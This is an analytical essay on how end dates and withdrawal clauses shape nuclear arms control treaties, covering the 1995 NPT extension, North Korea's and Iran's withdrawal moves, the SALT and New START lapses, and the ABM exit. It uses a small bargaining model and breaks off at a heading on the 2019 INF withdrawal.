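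Canada collected signatures for a one-sentence resolution continuing the treaty indefinitely. The resolution had 65 co-sponsors by 1 May and reached the legal majority of 90 on 4 May. Canada presented it the next day with 103 co-sponsors, and eight more joined later, for a total of 111. Indonesia's proposal had 11 sponsors and gained three more, according to the NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). Australia, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland slowed the growth of Canada's list by delaying their signatures. They supported indefinite extension but feared that the list would cut short negotiations on what the other states would get in return.

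### The decisions offered in return

The conference's president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, found that most supporters of indefinite extension also wanted more progress on disarmament. South Africa had suggested a way to combine the two aims, and he used it to negotiate a package among 25 delegations. Besides the extension, the package contained two decisions:

- The parties would hold longer preparatory meetings before each five-yearly review and would discuss substance there as well as procedure.
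- They adopted a set of principles and objectives. These included finishing the test-ban treaty by 1996, negotiating an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons, and making "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals.

The Arab states wanted action on Israel, which had unsafeguarded nuclear facilities and had never joined the treaty. They accepted a separate resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. It did not name Israel, but the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored it.

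Dhanapala described the extension as legally binding and the other two decisions as politically binding. Iran's ambassador called the result a "conditional indefinite extension". Rauf and Johnson disagree with him, because failing to carry out the promises would not release any state from the treaty. The states without nuclear weapons had therefore given up a legal means of pressure, the chance to let the treaty end, in return for more frequent opportunities to criticize.

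### Why there was no vote

Dhanapala and Rydell (2005), in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*, explain that Dhanapala, the conference president, feared a divided vote would show that many parties lacked confidence in a treaty that depended on their cooperation. A vote was also risky for the majority, and Dhanapala did not regard the result as certain. The non-aligned group wanted a secret ballot to protect its members from pressure, while the Western and Eastern groups wanted an open one, and the parties never settled the question. They had agreed to vote on all the proposals simultaneously, and many of Canada's co-sponsors liked Mexico's version.

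His first draft declared "by consensus" that a majority existed. Some states refused to have the word "consensus" attached to a decision they disliked, so he removed it. The final text says that the treaty shall continue indefinitely because a majority of the parties favours this. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes the outcome as a consensus that a majority existed.

On 11 May Dhanapala told the conference that a majority for extension clearly existed and no vote was needed. He asked for objections, heard none, and brought down his gavel. By Rauf and Johnson's count, 174 of the 178 parties approved the decisions this way. North Korea did not, because it had stopped taking part in decisions three days before the conference ended.

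The objections came after the decision. Malaysia's ambassador said that the extension lacked consensus and that a secret ballot would have produced a different outcome. Syria could not agree to the extension while Israel remained outside the treaty, and Libya said it was completely opposed. But none of them claimed that the decision did not apply to it, and Malaysia said it remained committed to the treaty.

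### By what consent the decision bound its opponents

The decision would have bound these states even if they had voted against it, because by joining the treaty they had consented to let a majority decide how long it lasted. Iraq complained that the procedure was unprecedented in international law, but as ACRONYM points out, this was a complaint about the treaty's 1968 text. Dhanapala's wording fits this basis for consent, because a state that disliked indefinite extension had only to accept that a majority existed, not to endorse the extension. Canada's list had already proved that the majority existed.

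The same states had also kept the right to withdraw under Article X.1. Bunn had warned that after a narrow vote the losers might "go home mad and even withdraw". Dhanapala also thought a majority of the parties might become dissatisfied and use their right to leave, even if they did not want nuclear weapons.

An outvoted state would have had difficulty justifying its withdrawal by the vote alone, because the treaty provided for a majority decision and losing one was hardly an extraordinary event. An Arab government could more plausibly have cited Israel's nuclear programme. Bunn and Timerbaev add that the other parties, as well as the Security Council, may judge a state's reasons, so leaving for a weak reason would have done a state more political damage.

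### What the decision changed

Before the 1995 conference, a dissatisfied state could hope that the majority would choose a short extension. It would then be free of the treaty when the extension ended, without having to give notice or explain itself, and no single government would bear the blame. Once the treaty had been extended indefinitely, a state that wanted to leave had to withdraw openly, as the United States later did from two other arms control treaties with no end date.

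Much of this restriction dates from the 1960s. Italy proposed a clause that would have let any party leave in 1995 on six months' notice without giving a reason. The Soviet Union and the United States rejected it, which denied individual parties an easy way to leave. The 1995 conference then extended the treaty indefinitely, so the parties could no longer end it together by simply letting it expire.

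The decision probably kept few states from leaving the treaty. Most of its opponents wanted to gain bargaining power over the nuclear states, not to leave. Indonesia's proposal would have kept the treaty in force until at least 2020, and Malaysia told the conference that the proposal amounted to indefinite extension with a legal basis for reviewing the nuclear states' conduct. In the model's terms, these states had a negative *D*. They valued the treaty because it kept their neighbours from acquiring nuclear weapons, and they would have stayed under any extension rule.

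Their later conduct supports this reading. The parties completed a test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force, and the Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Arms Control Today's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2017) attributes much of the treaty's crisis of confidence to the failure to implement the 1995 package. Yet the disappointed governments did not withdraw under Article X.1. The extension rule may have helped by making any departure an individual act that a government had to defend, but these states had little wish to leave, so their conduct cannot show how much the rule mattered.

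*D* was negative for the United States as well. The treaty recognized it as a nuclear power while barring almost all other parties from becoming one, and the United States had sought a permanent treaty since the first draft. The majority rule let it secure that permanence without every party's agreement. If it had wanted to leave, 90 other votes could have extended the treaty, but the United States could still have withdrawn by giving three months' notice.

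### North Korea's two notices

North Korea is a better test of whether the treaty could keep a determined state from leaving. It joined in 1985. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks members' nuclear material, began to find discrepancies in its declarations. When the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993. The extension conference was only two years away, but waiting for it would not have helped North Korea leave, because Article X.2 gave the parties no way to end the treaty immediately.

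The three-month notice period did have an effect, because it gave negotiators time to change what North Korea expected to gain by staying in the treaty. The United States opened talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal. In the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Its restraint ended when the agreement collapsed in late 2002.

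In 1995 North Korea co-sponsored Indonesia's proposal to extend the treaty in 25-year periods. Had that proposal won, the treaty could not have lapsed before 2020, so North Korea would still have needed the withdrawal clause, Article X.1, to leave in January 2003.

Lawyers and governments dispute when North Korea's withdrawal took effect, and some dispute whether it did at all. North Korea counted the part of the notice period that had already run in 1993, so it claimed to be free of the treaty after one more day. But the NPT does not provide for suspending a notice, and Article 68 of the Vienna Convention provides only for revoking one. If the suspension amounted to a revocation, North Korea had to restart the notice period and remained bound until 10 April 2003.

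North Korea's reasons for withdrawing from the treaty are in dispute. In 1993 it cited American military exercises and the IAEA's demands for inspection, and the United States, Britain and Russia publicly questioned whether these were the "extraordinary events" that the treaty requires for withdrawal. In 2003 it blamed American hostility and pressure from the IAEA. On the strictest view, a state cannot use the withdrawal clause to escape the consequences of its own violations, so North Korea remains a party. The other parties have never decided whether it does, and at later conferences the chair has kept North Korea's nameplate to avoid ruling on the question.

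The dispute did not stop the weapons programme, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal, which it has not done. North Korea took the blame for leaving, but the blame was too mild, or came too late, to keep it in the treaty.

Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that the case was not simply a failure, because the NPT and the IAEA exposed the violations and gave other states the evidence they needed to act, as the two were designed to do. They accept that the treaty could not by itself prevent the withdrawal, and they do not address whether the withdrawal was valid. Their argument gives a reason to value membership while it lasts, but it does not show that Article X.2 helps keep states in the treaty.

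### Iran's threats to leave

Iran has also used the withdrawal right as a threat. The Arms Control Association reported that, in talks with European governments in the early 2000s, Iranian negotiators sometimes suggested that Iran would follow North Korea out of the treaty if the Europeans pressed too hard.

The threat became more concrete in 2026. On 20 September, Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported that members of parliament had submitted a withdrawal bill. Nine days later, the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said parliament would consider such a proposal, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). On 15 November, Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reported that a senior member had questioned the treaty's relevance after attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities.

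On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, chair of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that several bills on leaving the treaty were ready and awaited a decision by the country's leaders (RIA Novosti, *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат*, 2026). He said that parliament would act quickly once they decided (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, *Fars*, 2026). A bill is not a notice of withdrawal under Article X.1, and only North Korea had given such notice.

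The attacks give Iran reasons both to leave and to stay. Membership did not protect its facilities, which makes staying less attractive. But leaving could provoke another attack, and three months' notice would give its opponents time to prepare one. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) suggested that the American midterm elections had reduced the danger of a full-scale attack for the time being, which would weaken one of Iran's main reasons to stay.

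In 1995, Iran and North Korea co-sponsored a proposal to extend the treaty in 25-year periods. Under that proposal, the treaty would have rolled over in 2020 until 2045 unless a majority objected. Iran would still have to give three months' notice to leave now.

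## The stronger side's leverage when US–Soviet and US–Russian arms limits expired

The main agreements on long-range nuclear weapons between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had end dates, and either government could let them lapse by refusing an extension. As each date approached, the stronger side could ask for better terms. An end date increases the concessions needed to keep a state that would rather stay, but it adds very little to the freedom of a state set on leaving, which could withdraw anyway. The two governments faced four decisions about extension between 1977 and 2026, and whenever one of them demanded concessions for continuing the limits, it failed to get what it demanded.

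### How an end date creates leverage

Suppose a treaty is worth 10 to each of its two parties. Without it, the leading state would have 8 and the other state 2. If the leader withdraws, it loses a further 1 and ends up with 7, but if it refuses to extend, it has the full 8. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the works cited here.

If the treaty has no end date, the leader has 10 if it stays and 7 if it withdraws. It can threaten to withdraw unless it gets better terms, but the other state has no reason to believe the threat. While they argue, the treaty continues and each side keeps its 10.

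The treaty ends on its end date unless the two states agree to renew it. Without a treaty, the stronger state would have 8 and the weaker state 2. A new treaty would be worth 20 in total, so a deal produces a gain of 10. If they split this gain equally, each gets 5 more than it would have without a treaty, which gives the stronger state 13 and the weaker state 7. Each had 10 under the old treaty, so the end date has shifted 3 from the weaker state to the stronger one, although neither has become more powerful.

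If the leader would have 20 outside the treaty, it keeps 19 by withdrawing or all 20 by letting the treaty lapse. The treaty is worth only 20 in total, and the other state needs at least 2 to do as well as it would alone, so the leader can get at most 18 by staying. It therefore leaves under either rule.

The table adds a leader that would have 14 outside the treaty. Its threat to withdraw is credible because 13 is more than 10, so the other state has to offer it 13. Each pair lists the leader's share first.

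| Leader's value outside | Treaty with no end date | Treaty at its end date |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Stays, 10 and 10 | Stays, 13 and 7 |
| 14 | Stays, 13 and 7 | Stays, 16 and 4 |
| 20 | Leaves, 19 and 2 | Leaves, 20 and 2 |

With these numbers, the end date affects the leader's choice to stay or leave only if the leader would have between 18 and 19 outside the treaty, the range between *r* and *w* in the earlier model. If it would have less than 18, the leader stays under both rules but gets more at an end date.

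### When an outside option affects the deal

The reasoning about the open-ended treaty follows the outside-option principle in economics. Economists had often treated a party's outside option, a term Stone applies to states, as the starting point for dividing the gains from a deal, so a better outside option always meant a better deal. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested this view against their own prediction that the option has no effect unless the party would prefer to take it. Their prediction performed well against the conventional one.

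The equal split at the end date comes from related work by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986). *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* shows that the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small, whether that pressure comes from impatience or from fear that the talks will break down. This solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If the parties can transfer value freely, it is an equal split.

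When bargainers are impatient, gains are measured from what each side has while the talks go on, which is 10 each under an open-ended treaty and 8 and 2 after a lapse. An end date therefore gives the leader by default the position outside the treaty that it would otherwise have to choose. Watson's *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* gives the combined rule for two parties who can both walk away: the outcome is close to the Nash solution, provided that each gets at least its outside option.

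*Bargaining foundations for the outside option principle* (2026) studies a seller who can choose among buyers and finds that the principle needs further assumptions. One is that the seller does not approach a buyer hoping the negotiations will fail. This is a strong assumption for arms control, because governments have sometimes entered talks with that hope.

The worked example also assumes that withdrawal ends the dealings between the two states. If they would quickly negotiate a new treaty, the leader could lose 1 by withdrawing, bargain from 8 and 2, and finish with 12 instead of 10. Its threat to leave would then be credible, and an end date would spare it only the loss from withdrawing. North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal worked somewhat like this, since it brought the United States into talks before the notice took effect. An open-ended treaty protects the weaker side best when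 a formal withdrawal would damage relations for years.

### Why warheads are harder to divide than money

In the example, the weaker state transfers 3 to the leader as if it were money. Arms limits are harder to divide than money because a higher ceiling for one side makes the other less safe. Suppose the weaker state loses 2 for every 1 the leader gains. The Nash solution is then 11 for the leader and 8 for the weaker state, so the leader gets an extra 1 from the end date instead of 3.

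Unequal limits are also hard to defend at home. In September 1972 the US Congress asked the president to accept no future treaty that held American intercontinental forces below the Soviet level. The leading state therefore tends to seek other concessions. It may ask for limits on weapons in which the other side is ahead, or for limits on its own stronger weapons to expire sooner.

Either side can veto an extension. The weaker side loses more from a lapse, 8 compared with the leader's 2, but the leader also prefers the old treaty to no treaty. If the weaker side doubts that the leader will let the treaty lapse, it can refuse to make concessions. When both hold out, the treaty may lapse even though both would have kept it.

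### Who was ahead at each end date

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 and led to a treaty on missile defences and two agreements on offensive weapons. New START was the last of the treaties that followed.

| Agreement and end date | Who was ahead | How the limits could continue | Notice for early withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 3 October 1977 | Soviet Union in missile launchers, United States in warheads and bombers | No extension clause, so both had to agree | Six months |
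| SALT II, 31 December 1985 | Soviet Union in launchers and land-based warheads, United States in bombers with cruise missiles | Never in force, so only by voluntary restraint | Six months, had it been in force |
| New START, 5 February 2021 | Neither in deployed long-range weapons, Russia in short-range ones | One extension of up to five years, by agreement | Three months |
| New START, 5 February 2026 | The same as in 2021 | Extension already used, so only by a new agreement or voluntary restraint | Three months |

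Neither side was ahead by every measure in any of the four cases. This made it hard for either government to convince the other, or even itself, that it would do well without limits.

### 1977: both sides keep the expired limits

The Interim Agreement of May 1972 froze each side's numbers of land-based and submarine-launched missiles for five years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022). An introduction to the text in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) calls the agreement essentially a holding action, because both governments meant to replace it soon with a more comprehensive one.

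The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers, including those under construction, and the United States with 1,054. The Soviet Union could also have up to 950 launchers on submarines, and the United States up to 710. Under the protocol reproduced in *1972 SALT I* (1972), submarine launchers above a set level had to replace older ones. But the United States had more warheads because it had started putting several on each missile earlier. It was also ahead in cruise missiles and had many more bombers, which the agreement did not limit.

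American officials treated the end date as a deadline for SALT II. The Ford Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, a paper from the files of President Gerald Ford's administration, states the goal of reaching further agreement before 3 October 1977. In March 1977, President Jimmy Carter proposed deep cuts, which Soviet leaders complained would benefit only the United States. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance then suggested a package of three documents: a two-year interim agreement, a treaty lasting until 1985, and a statement of principles for later talks.

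A package of limits with different end dates suited a government that led in one kind of weapon and trailed in another. During the SALT II talks, Carter proposed to put a ban on air-to-surface cruise missiles with ranges above 2,500 kilometres in a short-lived protocol rather than the main treaty. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that the Soviet side did not object and expected to consider the maximum range again for the period after the protocol expired. The United States obtained an early end date for a limit on weapons in which it was ahead. If the two governments did not then agree on a new limit, it would be free to build longer-range missiles while the rest of the treaty still bound the Soviet Union.

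The negotiators did not finish SALT II by October 1977. On 23 September the United States announced that it would keep to the Interim Agreement's limits while the talks continued if the Soviet Union did the same, and the Soviet Union made a similar statement. The two governments did not sign an extension, which would have formally prolonged the unequal numbers that Congress disliked.

The deadline does seem to have helped the talks. The day after the agreement expired, The Press' *Unscheduled summit talks ‘save S.A.L.T.’* (1977) reported a compromise. The United States would get an allowance for bombers carrying cruise missiles, but for fewer than the 200 its air force planned to deploy without an agreement. The Soviet Union would accept separate limits on its giant missiles and, in principle, some restrictions on testing and deploying new ones.

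Neither government demanded anything in return for keeping the old limits in the meantime. In the terms of the worked bargain, their statements restored the treaty's values as the baseline for the talks, so the side with better prospects outside the treaty gained nothing from the lapse. The pledges were weaker than a treaty in that either government could have dropped them without notice, but neither did, and they signed SALT II in June 1979.

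### 1986: Reagan stops observing SALT II

SALT II set equal ceilings for the two countries, including a combined limit of 1,320 on missiles with multiple warheads and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. The Senate never approved the treaty, and Carter stopped seeking approval after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Both governments observed it anyway. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that Carter promised in 1980 to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, said much the same.

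President Ronald Reagan disliked both SALT agreements but kept to their limits. In a May 1986 statement (Reagan Library, 1986), he said he had decided in 1982 not to undercut them as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, because he hoped to encourage serious talks on reductions. He accused the Soviet Union of failing to show that restraint, saying it had violated the treaty and continued a military build-up.

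In June 1985, six months before SALT II's end date, Reagan extended his policy of restraint and attached conditions. Poindexter's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* lists them: the Soviet Union should correct its violations, reverse its build-up and negotiate seriously in Geneva. Reagan's ability to make these demands in return for continuing the limits did not come from the treaty's end date, because he could have stopped observing the unratified treaty at any time. The Soviet government did not welcome the extra time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*, it accused the United States of "crawling" out of SALT II instead of openly renouncing it.

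American critics of SALT II hoped that its end date would settle the matter. In December 1985, the Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* described the date as a fast-approaching deadline that forced Reagan to choose, and argued that he was entitled to let the agreement expire. Policy did not change when the date passed.

The change came in May 1986. According to an internal note published by the Office of the Historian, the president tentatively decided to dismantle two Poseidon missile submarines, which would keep the United States within the limits for the moment, but to announce at once that it would exceed the ceiling of 1,320 in November. Giving up the submarines was a small sacrifice. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the reactor cores were exhausted and that refurbishing the vessels was not worth the money.

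On 27 May Reagan announced that future American decisions would depend on the Soviet threat and not on the SALT limits. According to the Office of the Historian, he objected that SALT II "was never ratified, would have expired if it had been ratified", and had been violated by the Soviet Union. The end date gave him an argument, but probably not the main one. *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian), in which he later defended the decision, says that the United States would not accept a double standard of compliance. He could have made that complaint just as easily about a treaty with no end date.

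The United States passed the limit in late November 1986, about six months after the announcement, when it deployed its 131st bomber equipped for cruise missiles, a B-52. Poindexter noted in his plan for the deployment that the government would not retire other weapons to make room for it. SALT II's withdrawal clause, had it been in force, would have required six months' notice, so a formal withdrawal would hardly have slowed Reagan down, but he would have had to invoke the extraordinary-events clause.

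Each government blamed the other. In the United States, Senator Alan Cranston welcomed the dismantling of the submarines but warned that talk of abandoning the treaty would invite the Soviet Union to abandon it too. In December the Soviet government said it would keep to the limits for the time being. Reagan had not obtained what he had asked for in June 1985, and the Soviet Union had not immediately retaliated against his decision to leave.

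### 2021: a warhead freeze as the price of extension

New START took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It did not limit shorter-range tactical weapons, of which Russia had many more. The first Trump administration tried to use the treaty's approaching end date, 5 February 2021, as leverage to bring these weapons under control.

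The Trump administration first asked China to join the talks, and China refused. In October 2020 the administration made a narrower proposal to extend New START for a year if both countries froze their total number of nuclear warheads, including tactical ones. President Vladimir Putin offered a one-year extension without conditions, which Washington rejected. On 20 October Russia said it could accept a one-year freeze as a political commitment if the United States added no other demands. But the United States wanted to verify the freeze, and the two sides never agreed on how.

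Of the four end dates, this was the one at which a government came closest to getting what it had asked for. Russia offered a temporary limit on all its warheads in return for little more than an extension of the existing treaty. It also used its own veto by refusing to accept inspections as part of the deal.

Russia had good reason to wait, because the American presidential election was two weeks away and Joe Biden had said he would extend the treaty. Biden won, proposed the full five years soon after taking office in January 2021, and asked for nothing in return. Russia agreed within days. A government can win concessions for an extension only while the other side believes it may let the treaty lapse. Biden plainly preferred the existing terms to a lapse, so the United States no longer had a credible threat, even though it had the same weapons as in October.

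### 2023: Russia suspends New START

When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, with three years of the extended term left, it said it would respect the numerical limits. The following month, a senior Russian diplomat announced that Russia would stop sharing all information about its nuclear forces with the United States, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). In June, the Biden administration said it was ready to discuss a future arms control framework without conditions (Madhani, 2023, *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty*). The two governments did not begin negotiations.

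By suspending the treaty, Russia escaped inspections immediately while keeping the part it valued, the ceiling on American warheads. A lawful withdrawal would have taken three months and freed the United States from the ceiling too. Washington protested but did not end the treaty.

The suspension also reduced what the United States would lose when the treaty expired in 2026. Through inspections and exchanges, each government had learned how many warheads the other had deployed. Once Russia stopped these, the United States would lose only a ceiling that it had to verify with its own intelligence. A state that would lose less from a lapse can more credibly demand better terms.

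### 2026: the treaty lapses

The parties had already used New START's only extension, so on 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries informally keep to its central limits for a year after it expired. Trump said in October that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but the White House never gave a formal answer. In January 2026 he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires", and said he would get a better agreement (Kimball 2026, *Trump on New START*).

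New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno set out the government's aims in Geneva the next day. He called Russia's superiority in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and said that a new agreement should cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address China's growing stockpile. He also said that the United States had reserve nuclear capacity that it could deploy if the president ordered it.

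The worked bargain suggests a reason for the United States not to accept Putin's offer. A year of voluntary limits would have let the talks proceed from the old terms, as in 1977, and so removed the pressure that the lapse put on Russia. Trump's promise of a better agreement fits this explanation. But Kimball notes that the administration had outlined no strategy for negotiating a new agreement with Russia or bringing China into talks, and Trump had said in July 2025 that the loss of nuclear restrictions was a big problem for the world. The administration's silence on Putin's offer could therefore equally be due to indecision.

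If the lapse was meant as leverage, one weakness was that some of the concessions had to come from China. New START had never limited China's forces, so China lost no benefits when the treaty ended. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said China would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage. He repeated China's view that the United States and Russia should cut first, and called on Washington to respond positively to the Russian offer.

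The other weakness was that the United States could not be sure of doing better without limits. Both countries could "upload" stored warheads onto missiles that carried fewer than they could hold. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told a Senate committee that Russia might quickly pull ahead in such a race. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) quotes her warning that it would harm American security to face "a rapid Russian upload campaign" and China's build-up at the same time. Russian officials worried about the reverse. In July 2026 Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, told RIA Novosti that the United States had confirmed it was ready to upload warheads quickly and to convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons.

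### From February to December 2026

Both governments seem to have kept roughly to the old limits after the treaty ended. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would observe them only as long as the United States did not exceed them. American and Russian representatives had reportedly discussed a six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi, but Christopher Yeaw, the American official responsible for arms control, said on 17 February, "I know of no such agreement". According to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, there was still no sign by late September that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers.

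This restraint resembles that of 1977, when each government announced its policy while the two were negotiating a successor agreement. In 2026, however, only Russia made a pledge, and it was conditional, and the two had no talks in progress. The restraint weakens whatever leverage the lapse created, because Russia gets most of what Putin asked for without giving anything in exchange. But it could end at short notice, and neither side has inspectors to confirm that the other is keeping to the limits.

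American plans may make a large build-up less likely. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes a Pentagon review that would put more emphasis on tactical weapons and less on being able to destroy an enemy's long-range forces. The need to target those forces has been one of the main arguments for a larger American arsenal, so the change could reduce what the United States expects to gain without limits. Some members of Congress want a larger arsenal regardless.

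Diplomacy produced little. In June the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw signals that Washington might discuss some issues but said it would first have to change its position towards Russia, the newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday". Russia answered the American demand to include China by asking to include Britain and France.

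Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable, and they announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue on the subject, either with the United States alone or among the three, the newspaper Kommersant reported. In December the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) confirmed that no negotiations were under way. Ten months after the lapse, the United States had obtained none of the additional limits it wanted.

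The United States did take much of the blame. Gatilov attributed the treaty's end to Washington's destructive position, and the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such treaties, faulted Trump for letting it expire and turning down Putin's offer. American officials pointed to what New START had left out. But neither Gatilov nor the association could accuse the United States of breaking the treaty, because Washington had only declined to replace it.

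If New START had been open-ended, the United States would have had to decide to leave it. To be out by 5 February 2026, it would have had to give notice under the extraordinary-events clause by early November 2025 and state its reasons. A president determined to escape the limits could have cited China's build-up or Russia's suspension and left on that same day. But Trump, who had called Putin's offer a good idea and later showed little concern about the treaty's end, might never have given notice.

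## American exits from the ABM and INF treaties, which had no end date

The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 and from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019. Neither treaty had an end date, so no government ever had to decide whether to extend it. In both cases the United States was legally free six months after giving notice, and nobody could block the withdrawal. But each treaty had lasted about thirty years when the United States left, which suggests that having no end date may at least delay an exit.

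### The same exit clause in both treaties

The ABM Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles. The two governments reasoned that if one side built such a defence, the other would build more missiles to overcome it. The INF Treaty of 1987 required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

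Article XV is almost identical in the ABM Treaty (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1972) and the INF Treaty (Arms Control Association, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 1987). It gives each treaty "unlimited duration" but lets a party withdraw over extraordinary events with six months' notice. The ABM Treaty also required a joint review every five years, but a review could not end the treaty.

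| | ABM Treaty | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Came into force | 3 October 1972 | 1 June 1988 |
| American notice | 13 December 2001 | 2 February 2019 |
| Withdrawal took effect | 13 June 2002 | 2 August 2019 |
| Time in force | 29 years, 8 months | 31 years, 2 months |
| Stated reason | New threats from terrorists and other states | Russian violation |
| When the United States stopped observing the limits | At the end of the notice period | On the day of the notice |

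### 2001: leaving because of new threats

President Bill Clinton's administration tried and failed to amend the ABM Treaty (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012). His successor, George W. Bush, wanted to leave it, and his administration first asked Russia to withdraw jointly. Boese reports in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld admitted spending "the better part of the year" on this. Putin refused. Like Japan's request for joint notice in 1934, the American proposal would have spared one government from taking the blame alone.

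Officials also considered suspending parts of the treaty rather than withdrawing. A month before the notice, Yoo and Delahunty (2001) advised the White House in *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty* on whether the president could do so. Bush ultimately withdrew under Article XV.

The diplomatic notes, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, state that several countries and groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that some countries were developing long-range missiles. They make no accusation against Russia and describe the relationship with it as cooperative. Joe Biden, then a senator, doubted that these threats met the treaty's test, but he also doubted that this argument would have "any practical political consequence of being able to stop the president".

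The Pentagon used the six months to prepare. On 16 April 2002, Boeing gave Bechtel a contract of about $60 million to build interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, with work to begin in mid-June, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Test Site Contracts Awarded*. The Southeast Missourian's *Work on missile defense silos will begin June 14* put the start on the day after the treaty ended. The first interceptor did not arrive until June 2004, according to Lang (2016) in *SMDC History*, so the notice period cannot have delayed the system much. It did hold up some research. In an interview in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Date set for work on missile defense*, the head of the missile defence programme said that the treaty had specifically prohibited a radar test he was now planning.

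### A quiet response from Moscow and the allies

Russia did much less than it had threatened to do if the United States left the ABM Treaty. Before the exit, Russian officials spoke of leaving a range of arms agreements, putting multiple warheads on land-based missiles and deploying new intermediate-range missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense*. When Russia's parliament approved START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, it wrote into the law that an American exit from the ABM Treaty was one of the extraordinary events that would justify leaving START II. The text appears in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000).

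When the United States gave notice, Putin called the decision mistaken but said it did not threaten Russia, which could already overcome missile defences (statement attached to Lavrov, 2001, *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*). Russia renounced START II the day after the withdrawal took effect. Boese (2002), in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*, considers this largely symbolic, because START II had never come into force and the two presidents had signed a new reductions treaty three weeks earlier. Putin was restrained partly because he wanted that new treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control Experts Fault U.S. Withdrawal From ABM Treaty*.

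American allies hardly objected in public. Two weeks before the notice, the UN General Assembly had voted 82 to 5, with 62 abstentions, to support preserving the ABM Treaty. Yet France did not condemn the exit, and a European diplomat described the allied mood to Boese as resignation, not support. A critic of the withdrawal who had predicted an international outcry conceded in a comment for the Carnegie Endowment (2002) that the world "went on without a hiccup".

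An early assessment, the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Post-ABM Treaty*, reported no known case of a country expanding its weapons in response to the American exit, but it warned that such a reaction might take time. In March 2018, sixteen years after the exit, Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to it. Retaliation that late can be serious, but it does little to deter a president who will have left office long before it comes.

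### 2019: leaving because of a violation

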